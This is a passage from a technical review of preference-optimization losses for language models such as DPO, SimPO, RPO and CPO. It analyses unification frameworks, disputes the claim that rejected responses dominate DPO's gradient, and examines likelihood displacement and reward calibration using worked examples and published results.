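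Different losses can also give similar results in practice. On a summarization task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% for seven tuned losses, some pairwise and some pointwise. With 500 test samples, chance alone could produce a spread of that size.

### Target margins from a reward model

RPO is general because both the distance $D$ and the target $b$ can be chosen freely. Sun and colleagues recover DPO from the KL version by making the target infinite, and IPO from the squared version by setting the target to ½ for every pair. Neither target comes from an actual reward model. If a prompt has three ranked responses and the rewards of neighboring responses differ by ½, the rewards of the best and worst must differ by 1, so no reward function can match IPO's target for all three pairs.

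Whether DPO and the KL version share an optimum depends on the data. With many independent labels per pair, DPO's average loss equals, up to a constant, the KL version's loss with the true Bradley-Terry reward gap as its target. With one certain label per pair, DPO's target reward gap is infinite.

No frozen reference model can produce SimPO. A frozen reference only adds a constant to each response's score, which leaves $d_w=d_l$, but SimPO's coefficient ratio is $n_l/n_w$. Sun and colleagues nevertheless list SimPO, for $\gamma=0$, as an instance with a reference model whose log-probability is proportional to response length. They note that this is not a valid probability distribution. It also gives the wrong loss, because it subtracts a multiple of the length from the log-likelihood, whereas SimPO divides by the length.

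Sun and colleagues also compared the losses in training. They trained on pairs ranked by a reward model and used the same reward model to judge the results, so the test measures how well each loss optimizes for a known reward model. The 8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, SimPO and the KL version beat the starting model on 70.5%, 71.6% and 69.1% of test prompts, while the one trained with the squared version beat it on only 63.3%. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 81.7%, 79.6%, 78.7% and 72.1% in the same order, from one run each.

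So the two versions of RPO ended further apart than DPO and the KL version did, even though DPO is the one with a different target. The comparison is imperfect because each loss had its own tuned $\beta$, so the two RPO runs may have had different optima. The search for the KL version also allowed $\eta$ up to 100, where a reward gap of only 0.1 gives a target preference probability of 0.99995, making the loss practically the same as DPO.

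### Priors

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, put the freedom in a different place. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and the usual RLHF objective, but replace the reference model in the KL penalty with a general prior $\zeta$. The steps that led to DPO then lead to

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\zeta(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\Big).$$

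They motivate this with mutual information, a measure of how much the response reveals about the prompt. The average KL penalty equals the mutual information if $\zeta$ is the best prior that ignores the prompt. To recover existing losses, however, they specify the prior by hand and let it depend on the prompt, as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ does, so the penalty no longer measures mutual information.

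R-DPO, a variant meant to curb DPO's tendency toward long answers, is the cleanest case. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\tilde z_w-\beta\tilde z_l+\alpha n_w-\alpha n_l\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length correction. To match it, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\zeta)$ must equal $\beta\tilde z+\alpha n$ up to a constant that both responses share. Solving for the prior gives

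$$\zeta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\alpha n/\beta}.$$

The exponential factor is never above 1, so the sum $C(x)$ is finite and $\zeta$ is a genuine distribution. Substituting it back produces $\beta\tilde z+\alpha n+\beta\log C(x)$ for each response, and the last term cancels in the difference. The optimum is now easy to read off:

$$\pi^*\propto\zeta\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha n)/\beta}$$

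This is ordinary RLHF with $\alpha$ subtracted from the reward for each token. In the earlier worked example, the chosen response is the shorter one, and setting $\alpha=0.01$ raises DPO's coefficients from 0.038 to 0.062. They rise because the prior already favors the shorter response, so the model's preference for it produces a smaller reward margin.

The framework identifies what R-DPO optimizes, as well as DPO and DICE, which repeats DPO with the previous round's model as the prior. The other five of the eight variants need a prior that contains the model being trained. For SimPO, Tutunov and colleagues use $\pi_\theta^{\,1-1/n}$ times a factor that depends on whether the response won or lost. This factor supplies $\gamma$, but it requires them to assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another for the same prompt.

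The derivation finds the best model for a fixed prior $\zeta$, so it does not hold when $\zeta$ depends on $\pi_\theta$. The formulas still match, but they can be made to match for any score $S$, because setting $\zeta\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-S/\beta}$ turns the loss into $-\log\sigma(S_w-S_l)$.

### Models of human choice

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people who give the labels, and replaces the Bradley-Terry model with axioms that also let them decline to choose. One axiom concerns lotteries, which show one of two responses at random. If response A beats C 30% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a lottery that shows B three times out of four and A otherwise beats C 60% of the time. Lotteries fill the gaps between a finite number of responses, as an older theorem about choice requires. The remaining axioms limit when people may abstain and require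 strengths of preference to add up consistently along a chain of comparisons.

These axioms imply that the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $F(u(x,y)-u(x,y'))$, for some utility $u$ and some strictly increasing function $F$. The sum $F(z)+F(-z)$ can be less than 1, and the difference is the probability that the person abstains. Bradley-Terry is the case $F=\sigma$. The axioms are still restrictive, because they exclude a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

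Other frameworks let the loss be any convex function of DPO's margin, but Zhou and colleagues require only that it fall strictly as the margin grows. Their main theorem is that every such loss fits every choice model that satisfies the axioms. In the proof, a third function absorbs any mismatch between the loss and the choice model. A loss for predicting a yes-or-no event has one part for "yes" and one for "no", and it is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes its average. Zhou and colleagues take the training loss as one part and solve for the other part that makes the whole loss proper. But preference training applies the same function whichever response wins, so the part they construct is never used in training unless the loss is symmetric, as DPO's is.

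For this reason the theorem doesn't determine the optimum. Suppose that Bradley-Terry holds, that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and that labels are unlimited. DPO's optimum for $\beta\tilde m$ is $\log 9=2.2$, which matches the 90% preference rate because $\sigma(2.2)=0.9$. The exponential loss $e^{-\beta\tilde m}$ also satisfies the theorem, but its optimum is 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% preference rate under Bradley-Terry. Halving $\beta$ in the exponential loss gives the same optimal $\tilde m$ as DPO, so in this case tuning $\beta$ would hide the difference.

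The theorem excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond the target margin. The version that Zhou and colleagues list as IPO stays flat beyond that margin, so its coefficients in the "Later" state of the worked example would be zero instead of −50.

Elsewhere the framework is easy to adjust. Zhou and colleagues derive R-DPO's length correction as $\log\pi_\theta+\alpha_i n_i$, where the positive constant $\alpha_i$ may differ for every response, but R-DPO uses one constant throughout. With a separate constant for each response, the expression can equal any number above $\log\pi_\theta$.

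### What each unification establishes

An inequality between two losses is weaker than any of these relations, because one loss can still rise while the other falls. Gorbatovski and colleagues write ORPO as ASFT plus a correction that is never positive when the two probabilities sum to at most 1. They infer that minimizing ASFT automatically minimizes ORPO, but this doesn't follow. If $p_w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while $p_l$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, ASFT's alignment loss rises from 0.80 to 3.00 and ORPO's falls from 0.105 to 0.019.

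| Work | Main assumptions | Free parts | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The loss depends on the model only through $z_w$ and $z_l$ | The two coefficients | Two shared vectors, but not a shared step |
| Sun and colleagues | Pairwise loss, target rewards | Distance, target margin | One formula; one optimum if $\beta$ and the targets agree |
| Tutunov and colleagues | Bradley-Terry, KL penalty | Prior | One formula; a known optimum for the three variants with a fixed prior |
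| Zhou and colleagues | Choice axioms, strictly decreasing loss | Regularizer, choice function, second part of the loss | One formula |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | One training protocol, tuned settings | None | Similar quality on some tasks, by experiment |

### Can a framework that fits everything predict anything?

We learn nothing about a loss by finding it in a framework that can contain every loss. This objection holds for priors that contain the trained model, and for the freedom to pair any decreasing loss with any choice model.

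It fails once the free part is restricted. With a fixed prior, Tutunov and colleagues' loss must have $d_w=d_l$, which excludes SimPO. Zhou and colleagues prove a sharper result about the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. If the penalty comes from a proper loss, there are more than two possible responses, and the loss for each response depends only on that response's own probability, then the loss must be the logarithm, up to constants, and the penalty must be the KL divergence. Using a reward score other than DPO's log-ratio therefore requires dropping one of these conditions or working outside the framework.

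Defenders can also reply that a framework shows which parts a researcher can vary separately. This let Sun and colleagues change the distance while keeping the data and the judge fixed, and find that going from two responses per prompt to four made little difference. RainbowPO, which combines improvements from several variants, also relies on separating the parts this way. Zhou and colleagues used their framework to try three non-convex losses on a 2-billion-parameter model. These won 54.5%, 53.0% and 44.6% of comparisons against the exponential loss, averaged over two runs. This is too little evidence to recommend any of them, but it shows that such losses can train a model.

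Parts that are separate in the formula can still interact in training. In RPO's squared version, raising $\eta$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, apart from the overall size of the loss, so only their ratio needs tuning. In the KL version, both need tuning because the target passes through a sigmoid first. A researcher who switches between the two distances therefore has to search for $\beta$ and $\eta$ again, and that search may account for part of the difference in results.

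## Whether the rejected response dominates the gradient

DPO multiplies the likelihood gradients of the preferred and rejected responses by the same coefficient. Many papers still claim that the rejected response dominates DPO's gradient, and does so more as training goes on, until the model learns only what to avoid. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, used this argument to explain why DPO struggles to make preferred responses more likely and why it works poorly after weak SFT. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, extended the argument and added experiments. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) and *SGDPO* (2025) repeat it.

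### Derivatives with respect to the probabilities

Feng and colleagues write the loss in terms of the density ratios $q=e^{\tilde z}$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\frac{q_w^\beta}{q_w^\beta+q_l^\beta}$$

Let $d=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ be DPO's usual coefficient. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_w}=-\frac{d}{q_w},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q_l}=\frac{d}{q_l}.$$

The rejected derivative is larger than the chosen one by the factor $q_w/q_l$, which exceeds 1 once the margin has grown. Yan and colleagues differentiate with respect to the probabilities $p_w=e^{z_w}$ and $p_l=e^{z_l}$ and get the factor $p_w/p_l$. As $p_l$ goes to zero with $p_w$ fixed, the chosen derivative goes to zero and the rejected one goes to infinity (for $\beta<1$). They conclude from this limit that DPO loses its ability to improve the chosen response.

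The calculus is correct, but the two factors are very different. For the worked pair with log-likelihoods of −80 and −200, $q_w/q_l$ is $e^5$, or about 148, while $p_w/p_l$ is $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$. One training step can't favor the rejected response by both amounts. The first factor is just the exponential of the margin, $e^{\tilde m}$, and most of the second was there before training.

### From probabilities to parameters

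The mistake is to read a derivative with respect to a probability as the speed at which training changes that probability. Training changes the parameters, and a probability's gradient with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm: $\nabla_\theta p=p\,\nabla_\theta\log p=p\,s$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac{d}{p_w}\,(p_w s_w)+\frac{d}{p_l}\,(p_l s_l)=-d\,s_w+d\,s_l.$$

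Both probabilities cancel. The ratios also cancel, since $\nabla_\theta q=q\,s$. None of the papers that make the argument includes this derivation, though some are at most one step away from it.

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the supposed imbalance with a pair where $p_w=0.10$, $p_l=0.02$ and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the gradient coefficient $d$ is 0.046. The derivatives of the loss with respect to $p_w$ and $p_l$ are −0.46 and 2.30, so the one for the rejected response is five times as large in magnitude. Multiplying each by its own probability gives the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities, −0.046 and 0.046, which are equal in magnitude.

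In the simplest model, each response has one parameter, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives the derivatives for this case, which are equal and opposite for the two responses. Suppose a step raises the chosen logit by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one by 0.1. The chosen probability goes from 0.100 to 0.110 and the rejected one from 0.020 to 0.018. The chosen probability moves almost five times as far, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts.

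The argument would be right for a model whose parameters were the probabilities. Gradient descent would then lower $p_l$ five times as fast as it raised $p_w$. Feng and colleagues' main evidence is a plot of the gradient over the plane of the two probabilities, and its arrows would show the training steps of such a model. Language models compute their probabilities from logits, so the arrows don't show how language models train. Feng and colleagues left experiments to future work.

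### Does the gradient explode as the rejected response becomes unlikely?

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) do differentiate with respect to the parameters, but write $s_l$ as $\nabla p_l/p_l$. Xiao and colleagues infer that this term becomes extremely large as $p_l$ approaches zero, but they overlook the numerator, which shrinks in proportion to $p_l$.

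*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient of a single token's log-probability with respect to the logits. Its entries are $1-p$ for the token itself and, for every other token, minus that token's probability. The length of this vector never exceeds $\sqrt2$. If there are only two possible tokens, cutting one token's probability from one half to one in a million doubles the length, while $1/p$ grows 500,000-fold. DPO's coefficient also shrinks as $p_l$ falls with $p_w$ fixed, which weakens the push on both responses.

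InfoPO's loss is $-z_w+e^{\tilde z_l}$, up to a constant. Its coefficients are 1 for the chosen response and $e^{\tilde z_l}$ for the rejected one. In the worked pair, where $\tilde z_l=-3$, the chosen response's coefficient is about 20 times the rejected one's. Xiao and colleagues found that the chosen likelihood of Mistral-7B fell less with InfoPO than with DPO. The coefficient ratio is a plausible explanation, and it doesn't require DPO's gradient to have exploded.

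### Near misses in the literature

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues take derivatives with respect to the logits of single tokens and find that the chosen and rejected gradients are on the same scale. They add that the imbalance returns over the whole sequence. But the gradient of a response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and summing them doesn't bring back a factor of $1/p$.

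In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute DPO's main weaknesses to the ratio $p_w/p_l$. Yet their first theorem shows that a DPO step changes the two responses' logits by equal and opposite amounts, if the logits' gradients have similar lengths and don't overlap. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues come closest to the correction, stating that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to log-probabilities and imbalanced only with respect to probabilities. They still treat the imbalance as a defect that a new loss should fix.

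Ma and colleagues and Yan and colleagues also contrast DPO with training a separate reward model, which they call balanced. However, they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to the reward, and DPO's loss with respect to the probability. DPO's reward is $\beta\tilde z$, and the derivatives of its loss with respect to the chosen and rejected rewards are $-\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$ and $\sigma(-\beta\tilde m)$, exactly as for a reward model. Differentiating a reward model's loss with respect to $e^r$ would produce the same "imbalance".

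### What happens when methods rebalance the gradient

If the imbalance were real, removing it should help. Equalizing the derivatives with respect to $p_w$ and $p_l$ requires multiplying DPO's chosen coefficient by $p_w/p_l$. Ma and colleagues found that this often makes the gradient too large for stable training, which isn't surprising when the factor can be $10^{52}$. Their final method, Balanced-DPO, instead uses two weights that sum to 1 and depend on the log-likelihoods. In the worked pair, the weights would be 0.71 and 0.29, mostly because the rejected response is longer.

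On the SafeRLHF dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.78 for helpfulness with Balanced-DPO and −0.69 with DPO. Its harm score was also lower with Balanced-DPO, at −4.13 compared with −1.94. These are large gains, but DPO's two weights are both 1, so Balanced-DPO also roughly halves $\beta$. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rebalancing the weights from the effect of the smaller $\beta$.

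AdaDPO multiplies the chosen side's $\beta$ by an estimate of $q_w/q_l$, computed from per-token averages and capped at 2. This factor is 1.04 for the worked pair, but exact balance would require 148. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. AdaDPO beat DPO in 13 of them on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. At their best settings, AdaDPO reached 48.3% and DPO 46.4%, with a reported standard deviation of 1.8 points.

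They also varied the cap at $\beta=0.01$. A higher cap lets the method come closer to its intended balance, but the win rate fell from 44.2% at a cap of 2 to 38.4% at 5 and 34.9% at 10. A mild shift toward the chosen response may well help, but these results give no reason to think that it helps by correcting the probability ratio.

### Why rejected likelihoods still fall faster

In many DPO runs, the rejected response's log-likelihood does fall faster than the chosen one's rises. Since the coefficients are equal, the cause must lie in the likelihood gradients. For a small step of size $\eta$, Chen and colleagues' equations for the likelihoods give

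$$\Delta z_w\approx\eta d\,\big(\|s_w\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l\big),\qquad -\Delta z_l\approx\eta d\,\big(\|s_l\|^2-s_w\cdot s_l\big).$$

The dot product $s_w\cdot s_l$ measures how far the two gradients overlap. It reduces the preferred response's rise and the rejected response's fall by the same amount, so the rejected response moves faster exactly when its likelihood gradient is longer. Overlap also increases the relative difference between the rise and the fall. For example, if the squared lengths of $s_w$ and $s_l$ are 1.0 and 1.2 and the dot product is 0.9, the rise is proportional to 0.1 and the fall to 0.3, so a 20% difference in squared length makes the fall three times as large as the rise.

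The rejected response's gradient can have a larger norm because the response has more tokens or less likely ones. Also, a log-likelihood can't rise above zero, so a chosen response that is already likely has little room to rise. In the model with one logit per response, let $p_w=0.9$ and $p_l=0.01$. The same logit changes of 0.1 raise $z_w$ by only 0.01 and lower $z_l$ by 0.19.

### The experiments in *3D-Properties*

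The title refers to three properties that Yan and colleagues attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into mere suppression, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They first looked for these properties in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, in which a three-layer neural network took a prompt and returned a probability for each response. Every prompt had one best response, which always won its comparisons. Four of the ten responses were best for some prompt, four served as rejected responses, and two never appeared in the preference data. The eight that did appear each started with a probability of 0.12.

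Early in training, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later the chosen responses lost probability too, and the two unseen responses gained it. Yan and colleagues plotted the derivatives with respect to the probabilities and saw the derivative for the rejected response grow sharply as $p_l$ approached zero. They attributed the chosen responses' decline to this growth. But that derivative equals $d/p_l$, so its growth mostly reflects how small $p_l$ has become.

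The toy result fits the other explanation better. If the network is replaced with a table that holds a separate logit for every prompt and response, each DPO step raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's, so the winner's probability always rises, whatever the step size. The factor $p_w/p_l$ is just as large in this table, yet the late decline can't occur. In the network, lowering one response's probability can also lower another's because the responses share weights. The early phase also fits what Yuan and colleagues prove about a simplified model that predicts a single token. When that model starts with equal probabilities on several tokens, the two likelihood gradients have a negative dot product, and DPO raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's.

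Yan and colleagues then trained two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics problems. The chosen responses were either the 33B model's own answers or solutions from the dataset, and the rejected ones came from the 33B model or from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. When both came from the 33B model, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers. The table shows the change in average log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected responses, calculated from the paper's values before and after training. It also shows the share of 2,000 test problems that GPT-4 graded as fully correct, which before training was 6.0% for the 13B model and 25.7% for the 33B model.

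| Source of chosen / rejected | 13B: chosen, rejected | 13B: correct | 33B: chosen, rejected | 33B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33B model / 33B model | −0.050, −0.059 | 7.9% | −0.003, −0.004 | 29.9% |
| Dataset / 33B model | +0.051, −0.306 | 4.8% | +0.158, −0.073 | 29.2% |
| 33B model / Qwen | +0.068, −0.174 | 4.3% | +0.002, −0.313 | 28.2% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085, −0.116 | 3.2% | +0.057, −0.078 | 28.6% |

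The rejected responses moved further in seven of the eight runs, so the observation behind the argument is correct, but the probability ratio doesn't explain the size or direction of the difference. In the second row, the chosen responses started out much less likely per token than the rejected ones. For the 13B model, the average log-probabilities per token were −1.68 and −0.92. If both responses had 200 tokens, $p_w/p_l$ would be about $10^{-65}$, and the chosen response should have dominated completely. Instead, the rejected responses fell six times as much as the chosen ones rose. The 33B model started from a similar imbalance, but its chosen responses moved about twice as far as its rejected ones.

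Yan and colleagues attribute the good result in the first row to the rejected likelihood falling slowly. Among the other three 13B runs, though, accuracy was higher where the rejected likelihood fell faster. The 33B scores differ by at most 1.7 points, which could be chance. The model's own answers also differ in content from dataset solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how fast the rejected likelihood falls.

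One of their remedies, Flex-DPO, gives each response its own $\beta$, which does change the coefficient ratio. With 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, the ratio is 1.25. At this setting, the 33B model solved 30.1% of the problems, compared with 29.9% with DPO. When they trained models to write poems, quality peaked near the same setting and declined when they lowered the rejected response's $\beta$ further. A correction by a factor of 1.25 would not noticeably reduce an imbalance as large as $p_w/p_l$.

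## When the chosen response loses probability

Preference training often leaves the chosen response less likely than it was at the start, even though its margin over the rejected response has grown. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The equations for a single training step show when it happens.

### One small step

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta=\eta(d_w s_w-d_l s_l)$. For a small step, a log-likelihood changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$, so

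$$\Delta z_w\approx\eta\big(d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,s_w\cdot s_l\big),\qquad \Delta z_l\approx\eta\big(d_w\,s_w\cdot s_l-d_l\|s_l\|^2\big).$$

With equal coefficients, these are the equations already given for DPO. When the dot product $s_w\cdot s_l$ is positive, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and raising the chosen response's probability also raises the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The dot product is usually positive, partly because the two responses share many tokens.

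DPO's coefficients are equal, which leaves three cases:

| Dot product $s_w\cdot s_l$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than $\|s_w\|^2$ and $\|s_l\|^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $s_l$ longer | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with $s_w$ longer | Rises further | Rises |

The dot product of $s_w$ and $s_l$ can't exceed the product of their lengths, so it can't exceed both squared lengths. The chosen response's probability therefore can't fall while the rejected response's probability rises. In all three cases the margin grows by about $\eta d\,\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, where $d$ is the common coefficient, so a developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't tell which case applies.

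Displacement requires the two gradients to overlap and the rejected gradient $s_l$ to be longer than the chosen gradient $s_w$. If they are equally long, their dot product can't exceed either squared length, so a small DPO step never lowers the chosen response's probability, however similar the two responses are. Yuan and colleagues often observed longer rejected gradients.

### The interval for the coefficient ratio

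Other losses can use unequal coefficients. Suppose both coefficients and the dot product are positive. Requiring $\Delta z_w\ge0$ and $\Delta z_l\le0$ then gives

$$\frac{s_w\cdot s_l}{\|s_w\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{\|s_l\|^2}{s_w\cdot s_l}.$$

Yuan and colleagues derived the two inequalities separately. Chen and colleagues combined them into what they call the disentanglement band, an interval for the coefficient ratio.

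If the gradients have length 10 for the chosen response and 14 for the rejected one, and their dot product is 120, the lower limit is 120/100 = 1.20 and the upper limit is 196/120 ≈ 1.63. The table shows the changes for several ratios, with $d_l=1$ and without the factor $\eta$.

| Coefficient ratio | Change in $z_w$ | Change in $z_l$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −20 | −76 | +56 |
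| 1.2 | 0 | −52 | +52 |
| 1.4 | +20 | −28 | +48 |
| 2.0 | +80 | +44 | +36 |
| 5.0 | +380 | +404 | −24 |

Equal coefficients produce displacement here, but they also produce the fastest margin growth in the table. A loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling therefore increases the margin more slowly.

Chen and colleagues say that when the ratio is above the interval, both likelihoods rise and the chosen one rises faster. In this example, that holds only up to a ratio of 3.8. Above that, as in the last row, the update mostly imitates the chosen response, which raises the rejected response's likelihood even more, so the margin shrinks.

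The width of the interval depends on the cosine similarity $\rho$ of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The upper limit is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.86 and the factor is 1.36. The factor would be 4 at $\rho=0.5$ and only 1.02 at $\rho=0.99$, so almost no ratio works when the gradients are nearly parallel. If the dot product is zero or negative, every positive ratio works.

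### Likelihoods in real training runs

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and tracked the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. With DPO and R-DPO, both tended to fall, with the rejected one falling further. With CPO and SLiC-HF, whose SFT terms raise only $d_w$, the chosen response became more likely.

With SPPO, a pointwise loss, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. In the form that Yuan and colleagues analyze, SPPO moves $z_w$ toward a large positive target and $z_l$ toward an equally large negative one. Suppose the targets are 1,000 and −1,000, and the log-likelihoods are −80 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one. The ratio of their coefficients is then 1,080/800 = 1.35. The chosen response has the larger coefficient because it is further from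 its target.

Chen and colleagues also measured the ratio and the interval while training four models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. On Pythia-410M, DPO's ratio was repeatedly below the interval and both likelihoods fell, while CPO's ratio was often near or above the upper limit and both likelihoods rose. The same failures were more pronounced on Pythia-2.8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's chosen likelihood fell only gradually.

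DPO's ratio is always 1, so whether it lies inside the interval depends only on the gradients. CPO's ratio is at least $1+1/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta=0.1$. If the two gradients have equal norms, a ratio of 11 lies inside the interval only when their cosine similarity is below 0.09. Chen and colleagues found low similarities with CPO, which made the interval wide, but CPO's ratio still often exceeded its upper limit.

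DIL-BCE behaved best, with a ratio that stayed inside the interval and near the middle. On Mistral-7B, after an early stage, it lowered the likelihood of the rejected response while largely preserving that of the chosen one. Its coefficients, $\sigma(-\tilde z_w)$ and $\sigma(\tilde z_l)$, may explain this. They start out equal, as in DPO, so with the gradients of the worked example both likelihoods fall at first. This raises the chosen coefficient and lowers the rejected one. If the gradients stay fixed, the ratio reaches 1.20 once the rejected log-likelihood has fallen by about 0.30 and the chosen one by 0.04.

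From then on, the loss keeps the ratio between the two limits. At the lower limit, the chosen response's probability stays constant while the rejected response's falls, which shrinks $d_l$ and raises the ratio. At the upper limit, the rejected response's probability stays constant while the chosen response's rises, which shrinks $d_w$ and lowers the ratio.

DDRO also treats the two responses separately, yet on Pythia-2.8B its ratio lay visibly outside the interval and the likelihoods didn't follow the desired pattern. One difference is that DDRO's chosen coefficient is fixed at 1. With the example's gradients, the rejected coefficient shrinks until it reaches 0.61, where the ratio is 1.63 and the rejected response's probability stops falling, having lost only 24% of its reference value. The chosen response's probability keeps rising, but its coefficient never weakens, so nothing moves the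 ratio back from the boundary of the interval. A small change in the gradients can then leave the ratio outside it. DIL-UKL, a relative of DIL-BCE, also has a fixed chosen coefficient, and Chen and colleagues describe both DIL-UKL and DDRO as staying close to the boundary on Pythia-410M.

The match between ratios and trajectories is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows from calculus that the interval predicts the signs of the changes for one pair and a small enough step of plain gradient descent. The measurements show that this approximation often holds in real training, but not that staying inside the interval makes a better model.

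### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues propose reward calibration, a correction that moves the ratio toward the middle of the interval. On a logarithmic scale, the middle is $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, or 1.4 in the example. Ratios fluctuate from batch to batch, and starting from the middle lets them grow or shrink by the largest factor before leaving the interval. Yuan and colleagues had already suggested targeting this ratio as a possible algorithm. At this ratio, the update is proportional to the difference between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1.

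The correction multiplies $d_w$ by a factor $a$ and divides $d_l$ by it:

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|}{d_w/d_l}}$$

For DPO in the example, $a=\sqrt{1.4}=1.18$. In the table's units, the chosen log-likelihood now rises by 17, the rejected one falls by 24, and the margin grows by 41 instead of 56. The correction changes only the gradients, not the value of the loss. Compared with DPO's own step, it pushes the log-likelihoods of both responses upward.

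Measuring the full gradients would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues use only the output layer. For the three larger models, which they trained using small added modules called adapters, they use the last adapter instead. They smooth the coefficients and gradient lengths with moving averages, and cap the correction so that the ratio stays inside the current batch's interval. Training Mistral-7B took about 3% longer on average. With the correction, the ratio spent more of the run inside the interval, and the likelihoods more often moved in the desired directions.

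The correction's effect on benchmark scores varies a lot. The table gives scores without and with the correction for five of the losses, averaged over six tests for Mistral and Qwen and four for Pythia.

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 | 26.91 → 28.77 |
| SimPO | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 | 26.54 → 28.84 |
| CPO | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 | 29.17 → 29.53 |
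| DIL-BCE | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 | 28.30 → 28.72 |
| DDRO | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 | 29.63 → 28.28 |

The two large gains on Mistral-7B are recoveries from runs in which training had evidently destroyed the model. Without the correction, DDRO scored 0 on both mathematics tests and 22.70 on ARC, a set of science questions where guessing among four options gives about 25. It scored 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

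In DPO's weak run, the scores on ARC, MMLU-Pro and BBH equal DDRO's to the second decimal, which could happen if both models gave the same fixed answer to every question. But the same DPO model scored 37.60 on GSM8K, slightly above the baseline model's 36.69, and its other two scores also look normal. A broken model would be unlikely to solve that many math problems, so a fault in the evaluation is at least as likely as failed training. If we substitute the baseline's scores on the three suspicious tests, DPO's average becomes 36.2, and the correction's gain over DPO falls from 12 points to about 0.2.

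The longer runs support the same conclusion. After two epochs (passes through the data), DPO scored 36.84 without the correction and 36.93 with it. The baseline's average was 36.13, so even the successful Mistral runs raised these benchmark scores only slightly.

Most of the Qwen gains are below 0.5 points. For comparison, the average score varied between 28.43 and 28.95 in corrected DPO runs on Pythia-2.8B when only the smoothing of the moving averages changed. The one larger Qwen gain, 1.33 points, was for DIL-BCE, although its likelihoods were already fairly stable without the correction.

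The strongest evidence for reward calibration comes from Pythia-2.8B, where it improved results for eight of nine losses, by 0.25 to 2.30 points. In AlpacaEval comparisons against uncorrected baselines, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the corrected DPO model won 70.56% of the time and the corrected DIL-BCE model won 51.43%. This matches the theory, which predicts that the correction helps DPO but has little effect on DIL-BCE.

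Even on Pythia, benchmark scores don't track the likelihoods well. DDRO without the correction, the run that broke the expected pattern, had the highest average score, 29.63. Correcting DDRO lowered its score by 1.35 points. CPO, under which both likelihoods rose, was second among the uncorrected losses.

Chen and colleagues used one learning rate per model for every loss, such as $3\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral-7B and $10^{-4}$ for Pythia-2.8B. A rate that suits one loss may be too high for another, and reward calibration also changes the update. Some of DPO's gain from calibration on Pythia might therefore disappear if plain DPO had a better learning rate. Testing this would require a separate learning-rate search for each loss, with and without calibration.

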